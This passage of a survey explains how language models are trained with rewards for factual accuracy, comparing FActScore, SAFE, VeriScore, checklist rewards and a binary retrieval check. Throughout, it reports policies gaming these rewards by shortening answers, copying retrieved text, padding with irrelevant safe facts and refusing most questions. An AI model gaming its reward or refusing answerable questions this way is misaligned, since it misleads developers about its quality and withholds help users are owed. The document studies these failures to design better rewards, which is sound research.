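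SAFE, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, extended the method to other subjects and checked claims using Google Search. Because it had no known article to check against, it needed an extra step to replace pronouns and vague references. It also added a check that each claim was relevant to the question.

Song and colleagues tried SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that the relevance check removed 11% of the claims, more than half of which were relevant. It once discarded an Italian castle's construction dates from an answer about castles. SAFE also tended to split text too finely. From a sentence about a museum, it extracted "Longwood House is a place" and three overlapping claims that Longwood House is a museum.

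VeriScore does the splitting, rewriting and filtering in one step. Its model reads each sentence with the question and a few neighbouring sentences, and extracts only claims about events or states that outside sources could verify. Three human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. But they had been told to favour lists with little uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce, and the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check.

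| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | Every piece of information | Every piece of information, rewritten to stand alone | Only checkable events and states |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Irrelevant claims | Count against the answer when people do the checking; the automatic version has no relevance check | Removed before the search | Checked like any other claim |

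FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore were all still in use in 2026. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses FActScore's algorithm, and *ElementCheck* (2026) compares a new method against SAFE and VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure, and Amatya and colleagues use it for long answers. The methods now use different models but follow the same basic steps.

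Some statements are hard to split into separate claims. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation without establishing that the victory strengthened the reputation. Explanations contain many such links, and a search often finds no page that states them directly.

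### When the search finds nothing

A "not supported" label depends on the documents as well as the claim. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with the search results for each claim. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. They were inconclusive for the remaining 42%, nearly always because they did not settle some part of the claim.

The researchers then looked harder at 15 of the inconclusive claims. Two were too vague to check. They confirmed one by reading the full web pages instead of only the search engine's extracts. Further searches on the other 12 found only weak evidence against one. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label.

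The claim about the bees therefore fails under all three methods, even though it is true. FActScore would reject it if it were missing from Wikipedia, even if a local newspaper had reported it. SAFE would label it not supported, unless the relevance check had already removed it. VeriScore would classify the evidence as inconclusive and count the claim as unsupported.

Other rules are possible, and they give the paragraph different scores:

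| Treatment of claims with no evidence either way | Score |
|---|---:|
| Count them as wrong | 5/7 = 71% |
| Leave them out | 5/6 = 83% |
| Count them as right unless something contradicts them | 6/7 = 86% |

Six of the seven claims are true, so the most lenient rule gives the right figure here. But it would give the same figure if the policy had made up the part about the bees, so using this rule in training would reward made-up claims that are too obscure for anyone to have contradicted.

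#### Wikipedia or the open web

A fixed collection such as Wikipedia makes results easier to reproduce, and developers can store it on their own computers. A fact's absence from the collection can also suggest that a claim is false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from the search assistant Perplexity and found seven that were apparently wrong, because Wikipedia should have mentioned the facts if they were true. One claim was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but her article did not mention the film and the film's article did not mention her.

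When a person is less famous, a claim's absence from the documents is much weaker evidence that the claim is false. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty percentage points for models that wrote long answers. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Some of the difference must come from true facts that Wikipedia omits, and some may come from errors that other websites repeat. The ranking of the models also changed, so using a fixed collection does not lower every score by the same amount.

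A policy trained with Wikipedia as the reference for checking claims would learn to produce facts that Wikipedia contains more often than other facts. Checking claims against the open web would cover more subjects but could also reward errors that many sites had copied.

### Avoiding a search for every claim

Checking every claim is expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to check 400 answers with commercial models, or about $2.60 each. At that price, checking the 61,440 answers in a training run like Yin and colleagues' would cost about $160,000. The price dates from 2024, and Song and colleagues also trained small open models to do the same work much more cheaply. However, the number of searches remains a problem.

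Several newer systems make checking more efficient. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one model to extract and check all the claims in roughly a single pass, once the evidence has been collected. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and reuses evidence, so it needs about a fifth as many searches as the most efficient system it was compared with. Chen and colleagues made VeriScore fast enough for training by running many steps at once.

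Developers can also gather documents before training, using the question as the search query, and then check every answer to that question against the same pages. But the more unusual a true detail is, the less likely the stored pages are to support it. For example, a search for "Who was Elin Marsh?" may return pages about her bridges and nothing about her retirement.

#### Moving the search before training

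Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, did all their searching in advance. Their method starts from what the model can already say about each question:

1. Before training, the model writes eight different answers to the question.
2. Another model extracts the claims, and a third checks them against a stored copy of Wikipedia. It labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
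3. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a *checklist* for that question. It has about 11 items on average.
4. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training examples for a *truthfulness model*, which learns to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

During training, a small model compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent, contradictory or missing. Suppose the Elin Marsh checklist has six items. The answer matches four, contradicts the one about the opening date and omits the one about a prize. Its checklist recall is 4/6, or 0.67, and its checklist precision, which ignores the missing item, is 4/5, or 0.80.

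The truthfulness model then scores every claim in the answer, including those not on the checklist, and the average score becomes a third component of the reward. The reward also includes smaller bonuses and penalties for general quality, format and length.

The parts of the reward pull in different directions. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles:

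| Reward for factual content | Precision | Recall at 32 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 |
| Truthfulness model only | 0.724 | 0.369 |
| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 |

With only the truthfulness model, the policy became much more precise but gave far fewer facts. It gave slightly more facts and was slightly less precise with only the checklist. Using both improved precision and the number of facts. The same language model, Qwen2.5-72B, labelled the claims used to build the rewards and scored the final answers, so the policy could have scored higher by learning that model's mistakes.

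Computing these rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. Preparation took about 20 hours, but developers can reuse the checklists and the truthfulness model in later runs.

#### What the model does not know

This faster method can miss factual errors. If none of the eight answers gives 1908 as the footbridge's opening date, that date cannot appear on the checklist. The truthfulness model must then judge 1911 from what it learned in training, and because it starts as a copy of the model that wrote the answers, it may make the same mistake. On a test with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, the 14-billion-parameter version was right 83% of the time. The original model was right 81% of the time when given a few examples, so the extra training on verified claims added little.

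Wikipedia corrects some of the model's errors before training. But once training begins, the truthfulness model gets no new evidence about the claims it scores, so this part of the reward is close to the plausibility standard. This reward works best where the model can already produce the correct answer but does not do so reliably.

Li and colleagues accept this limit as "an explicit trade-off between honesty and correctness". They want the model to express facts it has already learned, and they leave new facts to retrieval. Checking each answer against live sources would not fully remove the limit, because reinforcement learning can only reward the date 1908 if the policy sometimes writes it. But a live check could lower the score of an answer that gives 1911, pushing the policy toward leaving the date out.

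### Combining several sources

RioRAG takes its checklist from web pages instead of the model's own answers. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces it for assistants that read retrieved pages before they answer. For each question, a search engine finds a set of pages, and a language model extracts the relevant key points from each page separately. The language model then combines these points into one list, removing exact duplicates but keeping points that differ slightly. The reward is the share of the list that the policy's answer covers, with a deduction for excessive length.

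The model checks sources against each other when it combines the points. If one page dates the footbridge to 1908 and another to 1911, the model's instructions are to record the disagreement, using wording such as "Some studies suggest [...], others indicate [...]". An answer that reports both dates should match the list better than one that confidently gives 1911.

This is weaker than having several independent sources confirm a fact. A point from a single page can stay on the list, and the model has no instruction to consider which page is more reliable or whether one copied another.

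Building the list from separate pages seemed to help. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers, the trained policy covered 72.8% of the reference facts, compared with 54.7% when a 32-billion-parameter model gave each answer an overall score instead. On another benchmark, no retrieved page supported 20.9% of the incorrect facts, compared with 37.0% for a model that read the pages without this training.

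That reduction is notable because the reward does not directly penalise false claims. An answer that covers every point on the list but also includes an invented prize for Elin Marsh gets full marks if it is short enough to avoid the length deduction.

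## Rewards built from claim counts, and how models exploit them

RioRAG's reward counts the facts an answer covers but doesn't penalize invented ones. A reward for factual precision has the opposite flaw, because it doesn't penalize omissions. Chen and colleagues tried to fix both flaws at once. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer factual questions from memory and used web searches only to score its answers. They also trained versions with different parts of the reward switched off, which shows what each part does.

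### Why precision alone shortens answers

Rewarding precision alone favours short answers, because an extra claim raises precision only if it is more likely to be supported than the claims already there. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can write one correct fact far more easily than fifty correct ones, yet both answers get a perfect score.

The effect appears in their own first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. They had the model write ten answers to each question, kept the most precise one, and trained the model to imitate it. The most precise of ten answers is often one that says less. Average precision on their tests rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

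Reinforcement learning can take this much further. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions from retrieved passages, rewarding it for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, that share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the score for including expected facts fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

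Much of what remained was copied text. A sentence lifted from a passage is almost certain to count as supported, whereas the sentences that the model wrote itself failed the check 3.7 times as often. The researchers then tried two common remedies, a KL penalty and a penalty for copying:

| Reward | Words per answer | Text copied | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 74 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% |
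| Share of supported sentences | 14 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 60 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| The same, with a copying penalty | 37 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% |

A sentence is "empty" if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. With the KL penalty, copying stayed near its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the model refused to answer most of the questions.

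Part of the problem is that each answer gets a single score, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer is rewarded along with the rest. Pham and colleagues therefore scored each sentence separately. A sentence earned credit only if the model wrote it itself, it added something to the question, and the passages supported it. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median drop in the error rate of the model's own sentences was 38%, and the median increase in the number of supported ones was 46%.

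Answers from memory can shrink in the same way. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models only if every claim in an answer was supported, and subtracted a small penalty for answers with little detail. In biographies by one of their models, the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2. The researchers read the answers themselves and found that the model now refused about 30% of the questions.

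### Why paying for detail invites irrelevant facts

Rewarding the number of claims as well sometimes fixes this. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with FActScore as the reward. Precision on LongWiki rose from 0.53 to 0.65, but on LongFact a model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's only 29.6% of the time. When they added a term for the number of claims, precision on LongWiki was only 0.57, but the win rate on LongFact was 70.3%.

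Errors returned when Wang and colleagues used a similar bonus. They based it on how the number of claims in each answer, correct or not, compared with the number the model had produced before training. Answers became longer but were less accurate than those from any other version they compared.

A reward that counts only supported claims gives no credit for errors, but a model can still exploit it by listing correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered to talk about immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of correct facts about that subject.

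Nearly every claim in such an answer passes the check, so it scores well on both precision and detail. Answering this way also helps a model that knows little about Wildes. General facts about immigration law appear in many documents, so the model is more likely to recall them correctly and a search is more likely to confirm them. VeriScore doesn't discourage this, because it checks irrelevant claims the same way as relevant ones.

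### The three-part reward

Chen and colleagues' reward combines precision, detail and a check on relevance. Let $F$ be the number of supported claims in an answer and $T$ the number of all its claims. The reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer}]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The researchers choose the weights $\lambda$ for detail and $\mu$ for the judge's verdict. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains.

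The logarithm means that each additional supported claim adds less to the reward than the one before. The second adds $0.41\lambda$, while the 31st adds only $0.03\lambda$.

The 1 in $T+1$ prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also gives answers with more claims a higher score at the same precision, as Amatya and colleagues noticed when they tried and failed to reproduce the paper's gains. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim earns 0.50, one with three earns 0.75 and one with fifty earns 0.98. So even with $\lambda=0$, the policy has some incentive to write more.

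#### Three invented answers

Suppose the policy writes three answers to "Who was Elin Marsh?" Answer A makes ten relevant claims, nine of them supported. Answer B makes only three, all supported. Answer C makes twelve, all supported, but most of them are about bridges in general. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\mu=0.5$, and a judge that prefers only A to the reference answer, the scores are:

| Answer | Precision term | Detail term | Score without the judge | Judge's bonus | Full score |
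|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: relevant, one claim unsupported | 0.82 | 0.23 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| B: very short | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| C: mostly off topic | 0.92 | 0.26 | 1.18 | 0 | 1.18 |

Precision alone would score B and C at 1.00 and A at 0.90. The first two terms of the reward alone rank B last, but they still rank C first.

Without the judge, C scores 0.14 above the average of the three answers and A only 0.01 above it, so training mainly teaches the policy to write about bridges in general. With the judge's bonus, A scores 0.34 above the average and C 0.03 below it.

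In this example, A wins only if the bonus $\mu$ is more than about 0.13. Chen and colleagues used 0.1, which would still leave C ahead, 1.18 to 1.15. The smaller bonus did help in their experiments, perhaps because most real answers are longer. A bonus of 0.1 is worth about one supported claim in a ten-claim answer, but about four in a forty-claim answer.

### A preference judgement as the guard on relevance

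The relevance check is a preference judgement made by a copy of Llama 3.1 8B from before training. The judge reads the question and the policy's answer, writes its own answer as a reference, and decides which of the two follows the user's instructions better and is of higher quality.

Under its prompt, the judge "should not try to verify the correctness of any facts", so it applies the plausibility standard by design, while the claim checker handles accuracy. This division is sensible because a model with 8 billion parameters is unreliable at checking an obscure date but can usually detect that an essay on immigration law does not say who Leon Wildes is. The bonus is also all or nothing, so the policy earns no extra reward for beating the reference by a wider margin.

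The judge can still reward a false statement. Suppose an answer about Elin Marsh contains nine supported claims, leaves out the date of the footbridge, and narrowly loses to the reference. With $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$, it scores $9/10=0.90$. If the policy adds the wrong date, the precision term falls to $9/11=0.82$, but if the extra detail makes the judge prefer the answer, the bonus brings the total to 0.92. The more weight developers give the judge to keep answers relevant, the more errors the policy can add to win the comparison and still raise its score.

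A judge's preference can also fail to stop a model from giving short answers. Wang and colleagues gave a bonus when a model judge found the new answer more informative than the old model's, but the number of claims hardly rose. They suspect the judge kept choosing the new, shorter answers because the old model's contained so many errors, even though the comparison was meant to ignore accuracy.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead builds relevance into the count by crediting a sentence only if it is both correct and necessary to meet a list of criteria for the question.

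### Checking an answer in five seconds

The original VeriScore program took about two minutes to check each answer. Chen and colleagues had about 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning and sampled four answers to each, or about 16,000 answers. Checking them one after another would take about 22 days.

Most of those two minutes went on waiting. The original program sent one request, waited for the reply and then sent the next. Chen and colleagues changed each stage:

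- They sent all the sentences of an answer to the claim extractor together.
- They started web searches without waiting for earlier ones to finish.
- They sent all the claims and their search results to the checking model in one batch.

Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B shared the work of extracting and checking claims. The average time fell to less than five seconds per answer, which would bring the 22 days down to about 22 hours.

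Li and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they timed VeriScore on 50 answers. Running the steps in parallel cut the average time per answer from 234.5 seconds to 10.9, but the number of searches stayed at about 33 per answer. The checking also needs a lot of hardware. Chen and colleagues used 32 high-end graphics processors for it, compared with 40 for training the policy and generating its answers.

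### Training data and baselines

Chen and colleagues first tried to pick out factual questions from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, but the language model they used for sorting kept too many poor ones. They then had Llama 4 write new questions, giving it a few real user requests as examples of what people ask and a few LongFact questions that were not in the test set as examples of fact-seeking questions. This produced about 7,000 questions, such as how a credit card company calculates interest or why some materials conduct electricity better than others.

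They used 3,000 of the questions for the imitation stage and the rest later. The model learned to write out its reasoning before answering, but the claim checker scored only the answer. The prompt for the imitation stage included two worked examples in which the writer reviews remembered details and drops the doubtful ones. In an example about the Pech Merle cave in France, the writer is unsure whether the paintings include a bison and decides not to mention it.

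The researchers compared reinforcement learning with the imitation stage alone and with imitation followed by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs to make the better answer in each pair more likely. They counted the answer with higher precision as the better one. They used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%, because otherwise the model learned to write much shorter answers.

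### Results on six benchmarks

The six sets of test questions all require detailed answers. LongFact covers particular objects and concepts, Biography covers people's lives, and FAVA contains information-seeking queries. AlpacaFact and FactBench-Hard draw on requests people made to chatbots. Factory-Hard consists of difficult questions that people have reviewed.

The table compares the model before any training with the model after reinforcement learning. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer.

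| Benchmark | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

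The average hallucination rate, which here includes claims with no evidence either way, fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. The average answer contained 23% more supported claims, based on the paper's starting average of 23.5. The six starting figures average 24.1, which would make the increase about 20%. The number of unsupported claims per answer fell by about half, from 22.1 to 10.8.

The policy could not look anything up, so the improvement must come mostly from better use of what it had already learned. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model named a founder, gave a yearly number of emergency visits and listed the philosopher W. V. Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out all three claims and added the hospital's address.

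DPO raised precision almost as much, to 67.8%, with 25.7 supported claims per answer, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The DPO pairs rewarded precision alone, while the reinforcement learning reward included the relevance judge, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning is the better method.

### What each part of the reward did

Chen and colleagues repeated the training with different weights. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

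| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

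The paper's main results come from the version with $\lambda=0$, which had no separate reward term for detail. The increase in detail came from a reward that combined precision and the judge's verdict.

More surprisingly, training on precision alone made answers more detailed. The 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason, because it lowers the reward for very short answers. Pham and colleagues used the plain share of supported sentences, and their model's answers collapsed. But the two experiments also used different models and tasks, and Chen and colleagues' policy had already become less detailed in the imitation stage, so it had room to recover.

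Adding the detail term without the judge gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate of any version. The researchers found more statements in these answers that were true but too general to be of much use. With the judge, a small weight on detail added about four supported claims per answer and lowered precision by one point. With ten times that weight, the win rate fell below 50% again.

Someone choosing by precision and supported claims alone would therefore pick the version with the lowest win rate under GPT-4o's judging. That low win rate matches what the researchers saw when they read the answers, though it doesn't by itself prove that the answers were irrelevant, since a judge may also mark them down for style or honest gaps.

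### How closely the tests resemble the reward

Training and testing both used VeriScore's method and web search, but training ran the method with Llama 3.3 70B and testing used VeriScore's own specially trained models. The gains are therefore unlikely to depend only on one checker's mistakes. But both versions follow the same rules, so a policy that learns to exploit the rules will also do well in the tests. For example, the trained model's answer about Bellevue Hospital gives the address and founding date twice, and Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore gives credit for repeated claims.

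The win rate also overlaps with the reward. In training, the judge compared each answer with one from the original model, and the tests used the same comparison with a stronger judge and a different prompt. The win rate was highest on LongFact, which is also the benchmark closest to the training questions, because Llama 4 was given LongFact examples when generating those questions.

The Factory-Hard results call for particular caution. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model had a precision of 54.8%, compared with 22.3% for DeepSeek V3, a 2024 model with 671 billion parameters. The smaller model almost certainly did not know more about these subjects. It may have become much better at leaving out what it was unsure of, but its number of supported claims also rose from 7.8 to 20.2, and this was the only benchmark where GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers. A shift toward safe,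 general statements would produce the same pattern. VeriScore cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers did not have people check the answers.

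## One model trained on three different rewards

The claim-count reward needs a program to extract claims, a search for each claim, and a judge to keep answers relevant. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler score, which is 1 if a check finds no factual error in the answer and 0 if it finds one. (Tong Chen of the University of Washington led this study, and Xilun Chen led the FAIR study in the preceding section.) The team also trained the same starting model on two other rewards, the share of supported claims and a model judge's rating of overall quality. This allows a direct comparison between checking an answer against documents and judging how good it seems.

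### An all-or-nothing check

The researchers call their score the *Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward*. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the checker finds no contradiction between } y \text{ and the retrieved passages}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The checker is a language model, Qwen3-32B. Its prompt includes the line "Omitting information is not a factual error". The checker must give a 1 to an answer that includes information not found in the passages, as long as nothing in it contradicts them. A single wrong date, name, number or cause is enough for a 0.

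The longer paragraph about Elin Marsh would score 0 under this rule if the passages include the 1908 newspaper notice, because the paragraph gives the wrong opening date. Its correct claims would not raise the score. Without the date, the paragraph would score 1. The claim that she kept bees does not lower the score, even though no web page mentions it, but an invented prize would also be accepted if no page contradicted it. VeriScore has the opposite problem, because it penalises true claims when evidence is missing.

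#### Saved documents and a single reading

The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 selected the ones whose answers contained checkable facts. The researchers then ran a Google search based on the existing answer to each prompt and saved up to ten web pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three pages.

During training, a keyword-matching program compares each new answer with the saved pages and picks the eight best-matching passages, each up to 512 tokens long. The checker reads the prompt, the answer and the passages together, then returns a short reason and a score. Because it doesn't split the answer into claims, it can process two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

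Eight passages come to about 4,000 tokens, which may not cover every fact in a biography with thirty claims. The prompt also doesn't specify which source the checker should trust when two disagree. If the passages include both the newspaper notice and a tourist leaflet with the date 1911, either date contradicts one of them, so the safest answer omits the date.

### The three rewards compared

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which had already been through full post-training. Each training step used 16 prompts with eight answers each. The first comparison reward was a model judge's rating of each answer's overall quality from 0 to 10. For the second, which the paper calls VeriScore, Qwen3-32B extracted the claims in each answer and checked them against the saved pages. The reward was the share of claims it found supported.

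The researchers tested long answers with biographies and with questions about real, often obscure, people, places and things. The hallucination rate for long answers is the share of claims that retrieved documents did not support. They tested short answers with PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. Here the models could say "I don't know", and the hallucination rate is the share of questions they answered incorrectly.

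The table also includes AlpacaEval, a test of general chat in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The score is the tested model's win rate, adjusted for answer length.

| Model and reward | Long answers: hallucination rate | Short questions: hallucination rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Qwen3-8B**, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Judge's quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
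| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| **Qwen3-4B**, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| Judge's quality rating | 68.1% | 67.2% | 42.3 |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| Binary check | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

Both rewards that used documents made long answers much more accurate, while the judge's rating made them slightly less accurate. For the larger model, the binary check only slightly beat VeriScore on long answers, and the two were practically tied on the questions about obscure subjects, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The binary check did much better on short questions and general chat. *Only Say What You Know* later found much smaller gains from its own version of the binary check.

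Training on a fixed set of answers reduced hallucinations less. The hallucination rate on long answers was 60.9% when the researchers had Qwen3-8B imitate the most accurate of its own eight answers, and 53.4% when they used DPO.

#### Was the VeriScore run a fair rival?

The fall in AlpacaEval from 54.7 to 42.2 is weaker evidence against counting claims than it looks, because the reward in this run was only the share of supported claims. The FAIR team's model had also lost appeal when trained on precision alone, and adding a judge's verdict on relevance and quality to the reward solved the problem. A similar addition might have prevented much of the fall in this run.

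The runs also differed in length. The researchers planned to stop training if a model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. They stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, compared with about 2,000 for the others. By then, the 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score had already fallen by 23%. An earlier version of that model would probably have been better at chat and worse on facts.

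Using these tests to decide when to stop training also makes the final scores somewhat higher than they would be on fresh tests. Even so, the binary check seems to have done little harm to other skills. Across ten tests that also covered mathematics, reasoning and programming, Qwen3-8B's average went from 61.6 to 62.2 with the binary check and to 59.6 with VeriScore. Qwen3-4B's average fell from 58.7 to 58.2 with the binary check and to 57.5 with VeriScore.

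### What the judge valued

One example in the paper shows why the judge's rating improved accuracy so little. The researchers scored two answers to the same prompt, one with a factual error and one without. All three rewards gave the flawed answer the lower score. But correcting the error raised the judge's rating of that answer by only 0.1, because its rating depended more on thoroughness.

Training compares the eight answers to a prompt with one another. If adding detail raises the judge's score much more than correcting an error does, a detailed answer with a wrong date will usually score higher than a less detailed one with the right date. The policy then learns to add detail, some of which will be false.

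This is one example, and the comparison used only one judge prompt. The training barely changed the model's chat performance, and Qwen3-8B's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 87.2 to 82.2. The results show that this rating was a poor reward for a model that had already gone through extensive post-training. A prompt that put accuracy first, or a judge that could see the saved pages, might have done better.

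### Why saying nothing earns full marks

An answer that makes no claims can't contradict anything, so "I don't know" always gets 1 from the binary check. The reward therefore never favors answering, however confident the policy is. If the policy has a 99% chance of answering a short question correctly, it gets 0.99 on average for answering and 1 for declining.

The three invented answers from the previous section show the same problem. Answer A made ten relevant claims, one of which was unsupported. Suppose the unsupported claim is the 1911 date and the newspaper notice contradicts it.

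| Answer | Share of claims supported | Claim-count reward with judge | Binary check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: relevant, one wrong date | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0 |
| B: very short | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1 |
| C: mostly off topic | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | no claims | – | 1 |

The binary check ranks the most useful answer last. It also can't distinguish a short, relevant answer from a longer one that is mostly about bridges in general.

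Requiring every claim to pass the check can strongly favor short answers. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of passing, an answer with three claims passes 73% of the time and one with ten claims passes only 35% of the time. The expected share of correct claims is 90% in both cases, so a reward for precision would give both answers the same expected score. Checker errors increase the disadvantage of long answers, since one false alarm is enough to fail them.

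The binary check does remove the incentive to pad answers. If the policy adds ten safe, general facts to answer A, the share of supported claims rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but the binary score stays at 0 because the error remains. Padding an answer that already passes doesn't raise its score either.

#### How the KL penalty keeps useful answers

Since the reward treats all passing answers alike, something else has to keep the useful ones. In this method, that is the KL penalty. Passing answers all have the same $r$, so the ideal solution to the training objective multiplies all their starting probabilities by the same factor:

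$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\qquad\text{if } r(x,y_1)=r(x,y_2)$$

Here is an illustrative case with a small $\beta$:

| Kind of answer | Before training | Reward | After ideal training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detailed, with an error | 90% | 0 | almost 0% |
| Detailed, no error | 6% | 1 | 60% |
| Short, no error | 3% | 1 | 30% |
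| "I don't know" | 1% | 1 | 10% |

Detailed answers remain twice as common as short ones, as they were among the error-free answers before training. The conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports a proof of a similar result, that the method makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of error-free answers.

This also explains how a reward that never favours answering can still produce selective abstention. If the starting model usually gets a question right, most of its passing answers are correct, and correct answers remain the most common after training. If it never gets the question right, "I don't know" may be the only answer that passes, so it becomes the most common response.

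Real training adjusts one network for all prompts at once, so the policy may learn to write less in general before it learns which details are wrong. When Chen, Asai and colleagues varied the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty, $\beta=0.001$ led to very short, uninformative answers, with fewer errors but a lower AlpacaEval score. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 fixed this. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 successfully, while the one with Qwen3-4B used 0.003, so the short answers probably came from the smaller model. Developers would have to find a suitable weight for each model.

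A similar experiment did produce the expected loss of content. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave an answer a reward of 1 only if a judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentence in it. This is stricter than the binary check, because missing evidence also counts against the answer. With Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that met this standard rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but the average number of factual statements fell from 16.0 to 11.7. A score for covering the important points of each question fell from 0.459 to 0.334. In a second model, with 8 billion parameters, the average number of statements fell from 19.4 to 8.6.

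### Changing one part of the reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three rewards that each kept part of the binary check. All three gave a worse balance between accuracy and chat quality.

- One turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward by giving 1 to answers above a threshold of 0.5. The model still learned to exploit the score through its style of writing.
- Another used the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. This avoided penalising true claims with no evidence, but the model wrote more statements that were correct and less relevant.
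- The third had the same checker read the whole answer and rate its accuracy from 0 to 10. The model learned to write in styles the checker favoured.

The researchers conclude that the check works because it both assesses the answer as a whole and gives a binary verdict. The last two tests support this fairly well. The first is less informative because a threshold of 0.5 accepts an answer with nearly half its claims unsupported, so Answer A would pass easily. A threshold of 1 would have tested the all-or-nothing rule.

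### What the trained model stopped saying

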